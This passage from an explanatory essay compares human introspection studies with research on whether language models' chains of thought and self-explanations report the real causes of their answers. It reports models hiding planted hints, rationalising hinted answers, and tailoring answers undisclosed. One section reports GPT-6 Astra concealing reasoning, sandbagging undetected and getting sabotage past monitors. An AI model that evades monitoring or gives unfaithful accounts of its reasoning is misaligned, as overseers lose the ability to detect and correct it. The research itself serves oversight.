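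The observers still did worse than the participants, with an average correlation 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. For homes, the participants' own reports accounted for twice as much of the variation in fitted weights as the observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much. In Nisbett and Bellows's study, the observers had matched the participants despite having far less information.

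Morris and colleagues think that introspection is the likeliest source of the advantage, but they acknowledge that a participant might instead remember choosing real homes, or know that she is the kind of person who would hate a small one. They argue against this by noting that people with more experience of renting or of choosing films were no more accurate, and that observers similar to the participant in age and background did no better than other observers. This evidence is indirect, and a similar background is a crude substitute for what someone knows about herself. Morris and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to shift people's weights in a way they couldn't predict and see whether they report the change. Researchers have done this with language models, using the same kind of task.

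Even if participants were introspecting, they weren't reporting the mechanism of their choices. Morris and colleagues doubt that people could say how evidence for each option builds up in the brain until one is chosen. An observer with no access to anyone's brain reached a correlation of about 0.63, so accurate weights don't show that a person has access to the mechanism. Weights also summarise a hundred choices and may not explain any particular one, since a renter who knows her weights perfectly may have picked one of the homes because she misread the table.

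The fitted weights are also a simplified account of the participant. Morris and colleagues assumed that people kept the same weights and method throughout, and that no attribute changed the importance of another. In simulations, their procedure identified the right shortcuts in more than 80 to 90 per cent of cases, but the artificial choosers followed the rules that the models allow. A real renter might care about traffic only when a home is small, and if she said so, the comparison could count her correct answer as an error. Morris and colleagues therefore regard their figures as lower bounds on people's accuracy. That is reasonable if the models' mistakes are random, but a correlation between two simplified accounts doesn't measure how much of a person's behaviour either one explains.

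The models also included only the nine attributes in the table. Morris and colleagues randomised the positions of the two homes and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80 per cent of the time. Their accuracy scores did not measure whether people knew that they favoured one side. A renter could know exactly how she traded size against traffic without knowing that she slightly favoured the home on the right. The results are therefore compatible with those of the stocking experiment.

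Decision scientists had expected people to do much worse. When Morris and colleagues described the housing task to 147 of them, the average prediction was a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. But the decision scientists were almost exactly right about the other measure, predicting that 36 per cent of participants would name the correct method.

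### Parents choosing schools

The experts' pessimism about weights was consistent with a lot of earlier research. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, say that weights measured in different ways usually correlate at 0.40 to 0.70, and their own results were in the lower half of that range.

In four experiments, participants imagined choosing a high school for their children. Each of them made 14 choices among three invented schools, described by seven or eight attributes such as the graduation rate and the average rating from parents. They then reported what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. Cash and Oppenheimer estimated how much value each person placed on every level of every attribute, and calculated the revealed weight of attribute j as

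100 × (max Uⱼ − min Uⱼ) / Σᵢ(max Uᵢ − min Uᵢ),

where Uⱼ stands for the values of its different levels. If moving from the worst graduation rate to the best adds 3 points of value, and the corresponding figures for all the attributes add up to 12, the graduation rate has a weight of 25 per cent.

The average correlation between stated and revealed weights ranged from 0.45 to 0.54 across experiments and conditions. It was 0.54 in an experiment with 202 parents of teenagers, who did no better than a mixed group of parents and non-parents. The stated weights pointed to a different school from the revealed weights in 16 per cent of these parents' choices, and in up to 21 per cent of choices in the other experiments.

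Cash and Oppenheimer conclude that parents are likely to use the wrong information and choose worse schools as a result. But the two sets of weights disagreed in only 16 per cent of cases, so they agreed about five times in six, compared with one time in three if schools were picked at random. That agreement isn't strong evidence of self-knowledge, because almost any weights will pick a school that is better on most attributes. A useful baseline would be how often another parent's stated weights picked the same school.

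Part of the contrast with the housing results comes from the way the two teams calculated their correlations. Morris and colleagues calculated one for each person, across attributes. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated one for each attribute, across people. Suppose Ann's choices put 60 per cent of the weight on size, 30 on the kitchen and 10 on traffic, while Ben's put 50, 40 and 10, and each of them reports the other's weights. For both Ann and Ben, the correlation between reported and true weights is 0.92, because they both know that size matters most and traffic least. But across the two of them, the correlation for size is −1, because the one who cares more about size reports caring less. (With only two people it has to be 1 or −1, but the same pattern can occur in a large group.)

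Knowing what everybody cares about therefore doesn't raise a person's score on Cash and Oppenheimer's measure, but it does on Morris and colleagues', which is why Morris and colleagues needed the observers. They also ran a regression on all participants together that partly adjusts for attributes being popular with everyone. When people who used only one attribute were excluded, its standardised coefficients were 0.44 and 0.58 for homes and 0.43 for films. These aren't strictly comparable with the school correlations, but they are much closer to them than 0.80 and 0.86 are.

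The school experiments also had much less data on each person. Fourteen choices can't determine the value of five levels of seven attributes, so the statistical method fills in the gaps with data from the rest of the sample. Cash and Oppenheimer tested how much this matters by simulating respondents who chose strictly by the participants' stated weights. Even these respondents' average correlations were only 0.69 to 0.79, so the real participants' correlations were about two thirds of the achievable maximum. That maximum is probably too high, because the simulated respondents never made careless choices, which would lower the correlation even for someone who knew her weights.

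The instruction to pay attention may also have mattered. Morris and colleagues suspect that people can report on their choices better if they attend to their own thinking while choosing, and Cash and Oppenheimer describe no such instruction. Running the housing task without the instruction would show how much difference it makes.

In the school experiments, participants relied on someone else's verdict more than they said, and this result doesn't depend on which correlation is better. Cash and Oppenheimer gave some participants an additional overall grade for each school, from an invented website called The Cash Report. On average, this grade carried 12 to 17 per cent of the weight in their choices, depending on the condition, but they reported giving it only 6 to 12 per cent.

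### Magistrates deciding on bail

Loan officers and magistrates, who decide other people's cases, are closer than renters or parents to the people whom AI systems usually replace. When a court in England or Wales adjourns a criminal case, magistrates decide whether to release the defendant until the next hearing, with or without conditions, or keep them in custody. Most magistrates are unpaid and need no legal qualifications, but many have years of experience.

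For *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, Dhami (2001) posted 41 invented cases to magistrates. The 81 who took part had served for 13 years on average. Nine facts varied independently across the cases, including the offence; the defendant's sex, race, previous convictions and bail record; and the prosecution's request and the police's decision about bail. The magistrates decided each case and then ranked the nine facts by how much they had mattered.

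Dhami fitted three models to each magistrate's decisions on 27 of the cases and tested them on seven others. Two of the models added up all nine facts. The third, the Matching Heuristic, used no more than three facts and predicted a punitive decision (conditions or custody) as soon as one of them had a critical value. It correctly predicted 66 per cent of the test decisions, compared with 59 and 63 per cent for the other two.

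For 61 of the magistrates, the best version of the heuristic used a single fact. Only 13 of them had ranked that fact first, and about seven would have done so by ranking the facts at random. As a group, magistrates gave high ranks to facts that the law on bail mentions, such as the offence and previous convictions. They gave low ranks to the prosecution's request and the defendant's sex, but for 20 per cent of magistrates the heuristic used the request, and for 17 per cent it used sex.

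These results seem to show much less self-knowledge than the housing results, but the model is also much weaker. A coin toss would be right about half of the punitive and non-punitive decisions, so 66 per cent is a modest score. With nine facts to choose from and only 27 decisions, one fact may sometimes have fitted best by chance. *A Multi-disciplinary and Comparative Approach to Evaluating Pre-trial Detention Decisions* also cites evidence that magistrates sometimes decide the same case differently a few moments later, with agreement of 0.60 to 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the two decisions differ, a model that uses only the facts of the case cannot predict both.

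Dhami warns that a mismatch needn't mean a lack of insight, and prefers to call it a difference between a private policy and a public statement. A magistrate who knows that he follows the prosecution has an obvious reason not to say so on a form, whereas renters have no such reason to hide how much kitchens matter to them. Experience doesn't seem to explain the difference. Magistrates who had served longer were no better at matching their stated policies to their decisions, just as experienced renters and parents were no more accurate than other people.

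For *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, Dhami also observed real bail hearings in two courts over four months. Here the heuristic matched about 95 per cent of the decisions used to fit it, and still did well on other decisions. Each court's version used three facts, most of which were decisions made by the police, the prosecution or the magistrates at an earlier hearing. The article calls this reliance on others "passing the buck". In a questionnaire, the magistrates tended not to rate the three facts as important.

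The heuristic predicts the magistrates' decisions well, but the facts of real cases don't vary independently. Dhami reports substantial correlations between the police's decision and the defendant's previous convictions and bail record, but also says that the earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. If the police did respond to the defendant's record, a magistrate who truthfully said that he weighed the record could look as if he were copying the police. This can't explain the results from the invented cases, where the facts were unrelated and the prosecution's request was still the best predictor for some magistrates. Together the two studies make it likely that at least some magistrates relied on other people's decisions more than they said.

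The hearings also show how a magistrate's sincere account of how he weighs the factors can fail to explain a decision. Magistrates often had no information about the strength of the prosecution's case or the defendant's previous convictions. A magistrate who ranks the strength of the case highly may be describing how he would decide if he knew it, but the strength of the case can't be why he sent a defendant to prison if nobody had told him how strong it was.

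## Tests of whether language models report the causes of their own answers

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude can fluently give reasons for its answers. It has learned from a large amount of human writing, much of it by people explaining themselves, so its explanations are likely to sound plausible whether or not they report what actually caused the answer.

A user can ask a model for its reasons after it answers, which produces a post-hoc explanation. The model can also write out its reasoning before answering. Researchers call this written reasoning a *chain of thought*, and developers now train "reasoning models" to produce long ones.

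A chain of thought is more likely to be a cause of an answer than an explanation written afterwards. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates each token from all the text before it, including its own. The written steps can therefore help it reach the answer, like notes on scratch paper. But the model can also reach the answer through internal calculations that never appear in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that works out the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. If the prompt includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32, the model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, and a reader would take the error for a slip in arithmetic.

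Researchers can test whether a model's written steps affect its answer by altering them. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them and reworded them, then checked whether the answers changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found the answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others. This method can show that the text affects the answer, but not what the text leaves out.

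### Planting a cue

Experimenters test for omissions by planting a cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they gave the models example questions in which the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Barez and colleagues report that the models' explanations never mentioned the position and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers. Shoppers whose choice of stockings was influenced by position similarly gave other reasons for it.

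In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used six kinds of hint to test whether reasoning models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it. These rates are low, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention hints significantly more often than non-reasoning models.

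Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and slightly more explicit hints. Of the 10,276 answers that changed to match a text hint, 69.7 per cent came with an acknowledgement, according to another language model that judged the reasoning. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the size of the model. It also varied with the hint:

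| What the hint claimed | Changed answers | Acknowledged, by the main judge | Acknowledged, by a looser method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
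| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The last two columns differ mainly because the looser method accepted any matching keyword, while the main judge checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often not as a reason for their answer. A faithfulness rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young gives this as one explanation for why DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here and 39 per cent in the earlier study. Young's other explanations are the more explicit hints and possible updates to the model.

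Some of the changed answers may also have had nothing to do with the hint, since small alterations to a prompt can change a model's answer. A sixth hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, produced 186 changes in 5,976 attempts. If about that many answers would have changed by chance under any hint, chance changes would make up 29 per cent of the cases in the table's first row but only 6 per cent of those in the last. Excluding them would raise the lowest rate from 35.5 to about 50 per cent. Similarly, some of the students who named Tide may have done so for unrelated reasons.

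Young also searched for keywords in the chains of thought and the final answers separately. The hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but the prompt had asked them only to choose an option. Still, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

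### Cues that arrive by other routes

Many language models now act as agents that search files and read emails for users, so a cue can reach them without appearing in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue was the user's outlook, such as liberal or conservative, which was either stated in a plain summary or left for the model to infer from raw material such as emails. The experimenters put this text in the user's message or presented it as the result of a file search.

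Gema and colleagues counted how often the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's outlook; mentioning the cue was not enough. Every model stated such a decision less often when the cue was raw material than when it was a summary, and less often when the cue came from a search than when it came from the user. The share of all answers that matched the user's outlook without any such statement was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came from a search than when it came from the user.

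These results may understate how often the models disclose an influence on their answers, because an answer can match the user's outlook by coincidence. For example, a model might disclose every case in which it tailors its answer, while 40 per cent of its other answers match the user's outlook anyway. If a summary in the user's message influences 30 answers out of 100, 28 of the other 70 will also match. If raw emails from a search influence only 5, 38 of the other 95 will match. Undisclosed matches rise from 28 to 38, even though the model disclosed every influence. The total matches in this example, 58 and 43 per cent, equal the highest and lowest averages in the study. Gema and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the cue, but a firm position it takes with the cue could still match by coincidence.

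Another of their results doesn't depend on what counts as an admission. They asked a second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to identify tailored answers. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, it would rank them correctly 71 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Letting it read the chain of thought as well as the answer improved this by at most 2 percentage points.

### OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra

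Developers read chains of thought, or have other models read them, to catch an AI system misbehaving. The *monitorability* of a chain of thought is how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from it. A chain of thought can leave out many causes of an answer and still reveal a plan to cheat, so monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness.

Even this lesser standard has become harder to meet. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what its chain of thought contains and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. The model's technical documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI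 admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and adds that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules overall. It also notes that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to hide things. The tests therefore show what Astra can conceal when told to, but provide little evidence of how often its ordinary explanations are unfaithful. They still make a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour weaker evidence that the model behaved well.

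A separate worry was Astra's use of "looped Transformers", which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more calculation between one written token and the next. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed less by the effect on Astra than by the possibility that it would lead other companies to take the technique further, until models did all their reasoning where nobody could read it.

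### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Planted cues can reveal that a model left a cause out of its explanation only if that cause changes the answer. Two methods of adding 36 and 59 both give 95, so the answer doesn't show which one a model used. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) instead traces how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are patterns of activity that researchers can interpret, affect one another.

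The researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the rough size of the total, using something like a memorised table for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60". The other works out the last digit exactly. A total in the nineties that ends in 5 must be 95. But when they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding column by column and carrying the one.

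This is the textbook explanation. It justifies the answer, but anyone who had never seen inside the model would probably have guessed it, so it fails Nisbett and Wilson's test, which requires a self-report to be more accurate than an observer's guess. The mismatch isn't surprising, because training didn't require the model's description of addition to match its method. It learned the method by getting sums right and the description from people's descriptions of addition.

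Lindsey and colleagues also found a case in which a model's chain of thought was worked out backwards from the answer. They gave the model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. Its internal features indicated that it had started from the hinted answer and chosen 0.8 to fit, so the written steps were a rationalisation. Anthropic, where the work was done, argued that talking to a model can reveal only part of how it works, since even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

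### Weights that the experimenters chose

These examples show that a model's report can be wrong, but a fair test should also allow it to be right. Experimenters can run the test that Morris and colleagues proposed by *fine-tuning* a language model (training it further on examples of their own) to shift its attribute weights.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. They then used a new set of the models' choices to estimate the weights the models had learned,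 much as Morris and colleagues had done for renters.

Finally, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models gave each report in a separate conversation, so they couldn't look back at their choices and infer the weights as an observer would.

| Correlation between reported weights and those in the model's choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
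|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the instilled weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned model reporting them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned model reporting weights nobody had instilled | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The gap between the first two rows is good evidence that the fine-tuned models weren't relying on common sense. For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues trained each model to state the correct weights for half of the characters and tested it on the other half, so the improvement didn't come from memorising the answers.

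The last two rows concern 100 new characters, for whom the models had to rely on earlier training to choose, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. This result matters more in practice, because most of what drives a model's answers is not deliberately trained into it. It is also harder to interpret, because common sense can help a model guess these weights, and the training may have made the models better at expressing such guesses. One could check this by testing whether a different model with the same training guesses the weights equally well.

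Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models' accuracy to the correlation of 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for renters. The two aren't directly comparable, because the renters' figure is an average of each person's correlation, while the models' correlations pool the attributes of many characters.

Plunkett and colleagues also don't claim that the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning a model to choose low ceilings may have made it more likely to write that it likes low ceilings, even if the report doesn't draw on whatever produces the choices. The reports would then be accurate only because the same training had shaped both the reports and the choices, and they could become wrong if later training changed only the choices.

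### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether explanations still match a model's behaviour after that behaviour changes. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and trained it to answer questions of the form "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" They got the correct answers by running the original model with and without the hint.

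Training a model to explain itself can also change its behaviour, which puts the training examples out of date. Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it. The training example then teaches it to say that removing the hint would change its answer from A to B. If the model comes to answer B in both cases during training, that explanation is no longer faithful, because removing the hint would not change its answer.

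Guo and colleagues limited this drift by training the model to minimise

explanation error + λ × change in behaviour,

where λ sets the penalty for departing from the original model's answers. Some drift remained, and they looked at cases where the original and the trained model called for different explanations. The trained model's explanations matched its own current behaviour 79 per cent of the time in the task with hints. The figure was 82 per cent for moral judgements of people's stories, where the cue was whether the story was in the first or third person. It was 63 per cent for decisions to refuse a request, where the cue was the user's stated role. The training examples had described the old behaviour throughout. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better, so the effect depends on how the model is trained.

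They also copied internal activity from one run of the model into another, at many different points in the network, and measured how far each copy shifted the answer and how far it shifted the explanation. The correlation between the two shifts was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the answer and the explanation draw on much of the same internal activity, a connection that was missing in the addition case.

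The model may simply work out what it would answer with and without the hint, and report the difference. That would answer one of Woodward's what-if questions but wouldn't describe how the model reached either answer. Guo and colleagues similarly claim only that the explanations match the model's behaviour, and make no claim about awareness or full access to its calculations. They also found some evidence against their own view that the effect occurs only if the training examples stay close to the model's current behaviour.

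### A reset that resets nothing

Models also report on their own condition, for example that they are stuck or uncertain. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether such reports stay the same when only the surrounding wording changes. Four models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, for a different reason each time. With each action they rated their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could also use a tool that supposedly reset their "internal processing state" to a neutral baseline but only returned a message that the reset was complete.

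After using the reset tool, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although none of them completed the task. The drop ranged from 0.38 points for GPT-5.1, which had reported little strain beforehand, to 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A tool that only checked the system's status had a much smaller effect. The reset tool's description was enough to produce the drop even when the tool returned a neutral message. Telling the models to ignore such language and report only on the task did not suppress the effect in two of the four models.

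Part of the drop may be regression to the mean. The models chose when to use the tool, and its description recommended it for moments of high strain. Ratings taken at a peak tend to fall afterwards, even without a reset. The experimenter could have ruled this out by triggering the reset at random moments.

Szeider concludes that the reports can't serve as evidence of progress on a task, whether they are unfaithful or track an internal state that words can change. The second possibility is familiar in people. A patient who feels better after a sugar pill is wrong about the pill but may be reporting her pain correctly. The experiment therefore shows that the ratings don't measure progress on the task, but not whether they measure anything inside the model.

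### Does a causal link make a report introspective?

Barez and colleagues argue from evidence like this that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer. They set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought: each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the steps must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They don't require a record of every internal calculation, only a correct simplified account of the causes. The soundness condition is odd, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would itself contain bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues say soundness isn't strictly required, but then list it among conditions they call jointly necessary.

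They worry about how people use chains of thought. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique. By its classification, 21.7 per cent relied on a chain of thought as a true account of the model's reasoning. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 14 out of 35. They still recommend chains of thought for communication and monitoring, and acknowledge other researchers' warning that planted-cue tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness.

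Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, set a much weaker requirement. They count a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped to cause the report. In their first example, Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which included reading the poem aloud several times, although it had no means of doing so. Comșa and Shanahan do not count this report as introspective because it most likely imitates what human poets write about their work.

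They accept their second example, in which Gemini had to say whether its sampling temperature was high or low. This setting controls how random a model's choice of words is, and the model can't read it directly. At a low setting, Gemini observed that its responses had been consistent and lacked unexpected elements, and correctly concluded that its temperature was low. The setting had affected the text, and the text affected the report. (At a high setting, the same prompt produced a garbled denial that it had a temperature at all.)

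Anyone else who read the same text could have made the same inference, so the report would fail Nisbett and Wilson's test. Comșa and Shanahan accept this because some philosophers and psychologists think that people also introspect by interpreting their own conduct much as they interpret other people's. On that view, a man who concludes from his own behaviour that he must have enjoyed a party is introspecting. But a bank that wants to know why its model refused an applicant would learn nothing from such a report that an outsider could not have inferred.

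Plunkett and colleagues ruled out that kind of inference, and Guo and colleagues found internal activity that the answer and the explanation shared. Both results are therefore better evidence of a useful causal link than the temperature example. The results don't conflict with the conclusion of Barez and colleagues, because a report can have a causal link to what it describes and still omit the most important cause.

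### How far the likeness to confabulation goes

A model that says it carried the one resembles the patient who said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken coop. Both gave a fluent, sensible reason that was not the cause, and the wording did not reveal this in either case. Even when a model correctly diagnoses its own errors, an outsider may be able to make the same diagnosis. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models had to match three exam answers to their writers, and most tended to attribute a teenager's formal prose to an adult. After learning the correct matches, one of the least accurate models named stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations. That fits its pattern of errors, but Lee could see the same pattern from the results.

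Confabulation also has to be sincere, and nobody has established whether a language model believes what it writes. The word clearly doesn't apply when Astra hides its reasoning because testers have told it to. A chain of thought differs from human confabulation in its timing. The patient told his story about the coop after he pointed to the shovel, so the story couldn't have affected that choice, whereas a model's written steps can change the answer that follows.

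The greatest difference is that experimenters can check more about a model than about a person. Nobody can rerun a shopper's choice, but someone who has a model's weights can ask the same question again with only the hint removed and find out whether the hint changed that particular answer. They can also inspect the internal calculation, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Claude's addition. People who use a model through a company's online service can repeat the question, but they can't inspect the calculation, and they may not know whether the company has changed the model in the meantime.

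## Measurements of how much of a neural network's behaviour has been explained

The trace of Claude's addition covered a single calculation. To measure how much of a network's behaviour an explanation covers, researchers need a test they can repeat over many inputs. Some ask a reader to predict the network's outputs from the explanation. Others replace part of the network with a more readable model, or switch off everything the explanation leaves out, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

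### Predicting what a model will do

*Simulatability* is how well someone who has an explanation can predict a system's output on new inputs. In a forward test, the reader sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output, which is easy if the explanation reveals it. In a counterfactual test, the reader sees one input with its output and explanation, and predicts the output for a different input. Experimenters also collect predictions made without the explanation as a baseline.

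Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran both kinds of test with people in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), using five methods of explaining models that classify texts or rows of a table. They rarely found clear evidence that a method helped. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared explanations written by models with explanations extracted by an outside program. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions whose answer was not in the passage. The language model GPT-5-mini then tried to predict each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. It always saw the first question and the model's answer to it, and in some conditions it also saw an explanation of that answer.

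The outside program altered parts of the passage to find which sentence or word most influenced the answer, and Hong and Roth put the result into a fixed template. The models' own explanations were either chains of thought or short accounts written after the answer. The table gives the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
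|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Model's account after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Program's evidence, reworded fluently by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Fluency did not help, since the reworded evidence did much worse than a sentence in a clumsy template. Chains of thought did best, but much of the information in them was about the passage rather than the model. When Hong and Roth used Llama's chain of thought to predict the *other* models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points, so only about a quarter of the 24-point gain seems to come from anything specific to Llama. This is the same check as Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers. In one of the paper's examples, the chain of thought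 includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the second question is when that office was founded. Anyone who read that could guess that a sensible model would decline to answer.

The scores also depend on which model is the predictor. With DeepSeek-R1, Llama's chains of thought gave a gain of 17.9 points instead of 24.0, though the chain of thought and the influential sentence remained the best of their kinds. Hong and Roth leave open how closely either predictor resembles a person. If explainability is relative to an audience, these figures measure how explainable the three models are to other language models.

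Robot planning has a related measure that demands less of the observer. Yu Zhang, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2017), asked people to label each action in a robot's plan with the task it seemed to serve. The *explicability score* of a plan is

number of actions with at least one label / total number of actions.

If a robot takes ten steps to clear a table and an observer can't tell what two of them are for, the plan scores 0.8. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict people's labels, so that a robot could choose plans likely to score well.

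A wrong label adds as much to the score as a right one, for example when the observer thinks the robot has gone to fetch a cloth but it has gone to recharge. The score therefore measures how plausible the robot's behaviour looks. A robot can also raise its score by acting as people expect, which changes the behaviour instead of explaining it. The second measure, predictability, is closer to simulatability because it concerns whether the observer can anticipate the robot's remaining tasks.

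### A readable stand-in for the network

A reader can correctly predict what a network will do despite having the wrong idea of how it works. To study how a network works, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) built a *replacement model*, a more interpretable model that does part of the network's computation in its place.

A language model consists mainly of attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token using many simple units called neurons. Neurons are hard to label because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. This apparently happens because the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

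Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to take the same inputs as the MLP layers and reproduce their outputs. It has far more units than the original, but the training penalises it for using many at once. Roughly, it minimises

reconstruction error + λ × amount of activity,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers call the resulting units *sparse features*, because only a few are active on any token. People label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and many features turn out to correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For an 18-layer research model, the largest version had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the figures were 30 million, 235 and 21.7 per cent.

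The simplest test is to replace the MLP layers with the features, run the whole model and compare the outputs. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The test is strict because one early error can disrupt every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues also kept only tokens that the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Leaving out the easy tokens probably lowered the agreement, and leaving out the original's mistakes may have raised it. The 50 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the model's ordinary behaviour the features reproduce.

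A stand-in that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues correct the stand-in by measuring its reconstruction errors and adding them back as fixed quantities, called *error nodes*. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine which tokens the model draws information from. By construction, the corrected version gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the agreement isn't evidence that the features explain anything. The quality of the explanation depends on how much the error nodes contribute to the output.

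The next step is to draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the activity of the first multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

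Lindsey and colleagues used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly. The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, on a step that never appears in Claude's text.

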